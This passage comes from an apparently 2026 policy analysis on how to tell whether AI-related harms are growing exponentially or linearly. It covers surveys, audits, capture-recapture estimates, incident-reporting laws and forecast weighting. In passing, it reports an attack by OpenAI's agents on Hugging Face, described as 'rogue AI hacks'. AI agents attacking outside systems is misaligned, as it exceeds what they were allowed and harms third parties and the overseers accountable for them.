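Data that show how much reporting and use have changed can settle the question sooner. Developers already hold much of the data on use that researchers need. Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's figures on suicidal users to every chatbot. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80 percent to around 60 percent during 2024 and 2025, so more of the estimate depended on companies that had published nothing comparable. As of May 2026, Google had not released such a figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. If every large developer published the number of conversations on a dangerous topic each quarter and the share that received a harmful reply, researchers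 could calculate both trends directly.

Surveys can reach victims who never complain. If a survey asked 10,000 people the same question each year, and 1 percent reported a harm in the first year and 2 percent in the second, it would find 100 victims and then 200, as in the example above. A new complaints website would not affect the result, though the number could still rise if victims became better at recognising AI.

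Existing surveys mostly measure use, and their questions differ. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from December 2025 in which 32 percent of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice the share in 2024. In another, from October 2025, 35 percent of adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. Each survey is useful, but their results can't be combined to show a trend.

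Auditors can measure harm per use by giving every new AI model the same conversations and grading the replies by the same rules. OpenAI's tests of its own models come close, but the company presented some results only as relative changes and did not cover models older than GPT-4o. Auditors would also have to keep some conversations secret so that developers could not train their models on them.

Comparing two independent databases can show roughly how many cases both have missed. Suppose that database A holds 200 cases, database B holds 150, and 60 appear in both. A contains 60 of B's 150 cases, or 40 percent. If it contains the same share of all cases, the total is 200/0.4 = 500. The two databases hold 290 distinct cases between them, so both have missed 210. Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture.

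Repeating the comparison every year can expose a change in reporting:

| Year | Cases in database A | Share of B's cases that A also caught | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40% | 250 |
| 2 | 200 | 40% | 500 |
| 3 | 390 | 52% | 750 |

Database A's count almost doubles twice, but the estimated total grows linearly. An analyst with the overlap figures could recognise this in year three instead of year four.

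The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are a poor pair for this method because they draw on much of the same news. A famous case tends to enter both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. If 100 cases overlapped in the first example instead of 60, the estimate would fall from 500 to 300. Hospital or police records would be a better second source. Late additions are simpler to correct for, because the AI Incident Database has kept weekly snapshots since 2021. Forecasters can use them to measure how much a year's count usually grows after the year ends and adjust the latest count accordingly.

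### What companies must report

Mandatory reports depend less on publicity than news databases do. But the current laws cover few harms, and the public will see little of what companies report.

| Duty | Deadline | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
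| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53, frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, frontier developers | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No duty to publish |

*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, which notify the European Commission. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for such systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

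The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since August 2026. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, notes that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty will probably produce few reports until those rules apply.

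The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models (National Law Review). Its AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is less clear which incidents companies must report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, and that the law leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty.

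California's SB 53 will give the public slightly more information. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information every year, leaving out anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) points out that readers will not learn which AI models were involved. The reporting form covers the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. It does not cover how widely people use the model, so the summaries cannot show harm per use.

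The fourth yearly summary is due on 1 January 2030, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Even if incidents double every year, the summaries are unlikely to distinguish exponential from linear growth before then, and may not do so even in 2030 if the counts are small.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues observe that the California and New York laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Reports under those two laws will therefore not show how quickly ordinary fraud is growing.

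### Forecasts that can fail

A forecast can help settle the question only if it could turn out wrong. Forecasters should therefore state the measure, the rival curves and the date of the check before the data arrive. Epoch AI did much of this for capabilities, as described earlier. It also analysed four versions of each dataset, which differed, for example, in whether they included only record-setting models or all the main releases. Its main conclusions held in all four. Someone forecasting AI-related abuse reports could similarly run the analysis with and without Amazon's 1.1 million reports.

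Forecasters don't have to choose one curve at the start. They can give each a weight, then multiply that weight by how well the curve predicted the new count. If forecasts are typically off by about 20 percent, a suitable multiplier is:

exp(−(ln(count/forecast))² / (2 × 0.2²))

They then rescale the weights to add up to 100 percent. The table starts with equal weights and uses counts of 390 in year three and 520 in year four.

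| Curve | Starting weight | Forecast for year three | Weight after year three | Forecast for year four | Weight after year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 33% | 400 | 42% | 800 | 9% |
| Linear | 33% | 300 | 18% | 400 | 16% |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 33% | 360 | 39% | 559 | 76% |

After year three, the weighted forecast for year four is about 630 cases, which is more sensible than relying on 800 or 400 alone. After year four, exponential growth has lost most of its weight. But these counts come from the earlier example of linear growth with a 30 percent jump in reporting, so most of the weight is now on the wrong curve. The method treats each year's errors as independent, whereas a change in reporting affects every later year. A forecaster who expected such a change could add a fourth curve that allows for it, or correct the counts with overlap data before scoring them.

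Some of the forecasts described earlier can still be checked against later data. Deloitte's forecast of $40 billion in US fraud losses can be compared with the FBI's total for 2027 when that is published, and repeating the laboratory experiment with novices could test what the biosecurity forecasters expected.

Such forecasts are more informative when compared with a rival curve. A straight line through the AI Incident Database's totals for 2022 to 2024 gives about 330 incidents in 2026, while the hackathon team's exponential forecast is 438. In mid-2026, the database was on pace to exceed both. This is evidence against linear growth in the count, but the count could have risen this fast because editors were adding old incidents or journalists were looking harder.

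Forecasters should also state what would change their minds. For example, someone who expects US online fraud losses to grow exponentially could promise to abandon that forecast if reported losses for 2028 are below $32 billion and surveys show that victims are as likely to report fraud as before. Without the survey condition, a fall in reporting could make a correct forecast look wrong.

### Acting before the curve is known

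Governments may have to decide before they have a fourth year of data. Supporters of early action argue that waiting will be damaging if harm doubles in the meantime. Opponents reply that false alarms and premature rules also do damage.

California illustrates the case for acting early. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and later signed the narrower SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, blamed the gap on a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September 2026 Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, *Newsom orders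 California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The delay did little harm because the attack caused little known damage, but a more destructive attack would have exposed the same gap only after much greater harm.

The EU's experience supports the opposite view. The EU set dates for its high-risk rules before the technical standards that companies needed were ready. According to the 2026 regulation, the late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, similarly objected that the first version of the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

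A simple example shows which assumptions decide the dispute. Suppose that a harm cost $100 million in year one and $200 million in year two. A rule against it would cost companies $250 million a year. The government can adopt it now and repeal it after two years if it proves unnecessary, or wait two years until the curve is clear. Acting now therefore costs $500 million. The benefit is the harm that the rule prevents in years three and four:

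| Share of harm prevented | Benefit if harm is exponential | Benefit if harm is linear | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $360 million | $210 million | Wait |
| 50% | $600 million | $350 million | Depends on the curve |
| 80% | $960 million | $560 million | Act now |

Whether harm grows exponentially should affect the decision only if the rule would prevent between 42 and 71 percent of the harm. If the rule prevents half the harm, acting now is better when the chance of exponential growth is above 60 percent. That threshold rises to 80 percent if the alternative to exponential growth is a false alarm, in which only reporting rose and real harm stays at $100 million a year.

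Most rules also take time to prepare, which strengthens the case for starting early. Suppose preparation takes two years, and the government can drop the rule at the end of year four, when it knows whether harm is growing exponentially or linearly. Starting now would bring the rule into force in year five instead of year seven. Assuming the rule prevents half the harm, those two extra years are worth $1.9 billion after compliance costs if harm grows exponentially, and $50 million if it grows linearly. If preparation costs $100 million, preparing now is worthwhile when the chance of exponential growth is above about 3 percent.

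That result depends on preparation being cheap. Companies often spend on compliance well before a rule takes effect, as they did in the EU. If preparation cost $1 billion, the required chance of exponential growth would rise to 51 percent. Governments can keep the cost down by starting with work that is useful whichever curve harm follows, such as writing technical standards and collecting better data.

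No government can wait for a fourth data point on a catastrophe that can happen only once. But a decision about a two-year delay depends mostly on how dangerous AI already is, and only over a longer delay, such as ten years, does it depend mostly on how fast the danger grows. With a hazard that starts at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe within two years is 0.2 percent if the hazard stays constant and 0.43 percent if it doubles annually. That roughly twofold difference is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, since the middle half of their estimates for an engineered epidemic in 2028 spanned a factor of 200. Over ten years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent if the hazard stays constant and 77 percent if it doubles annually.
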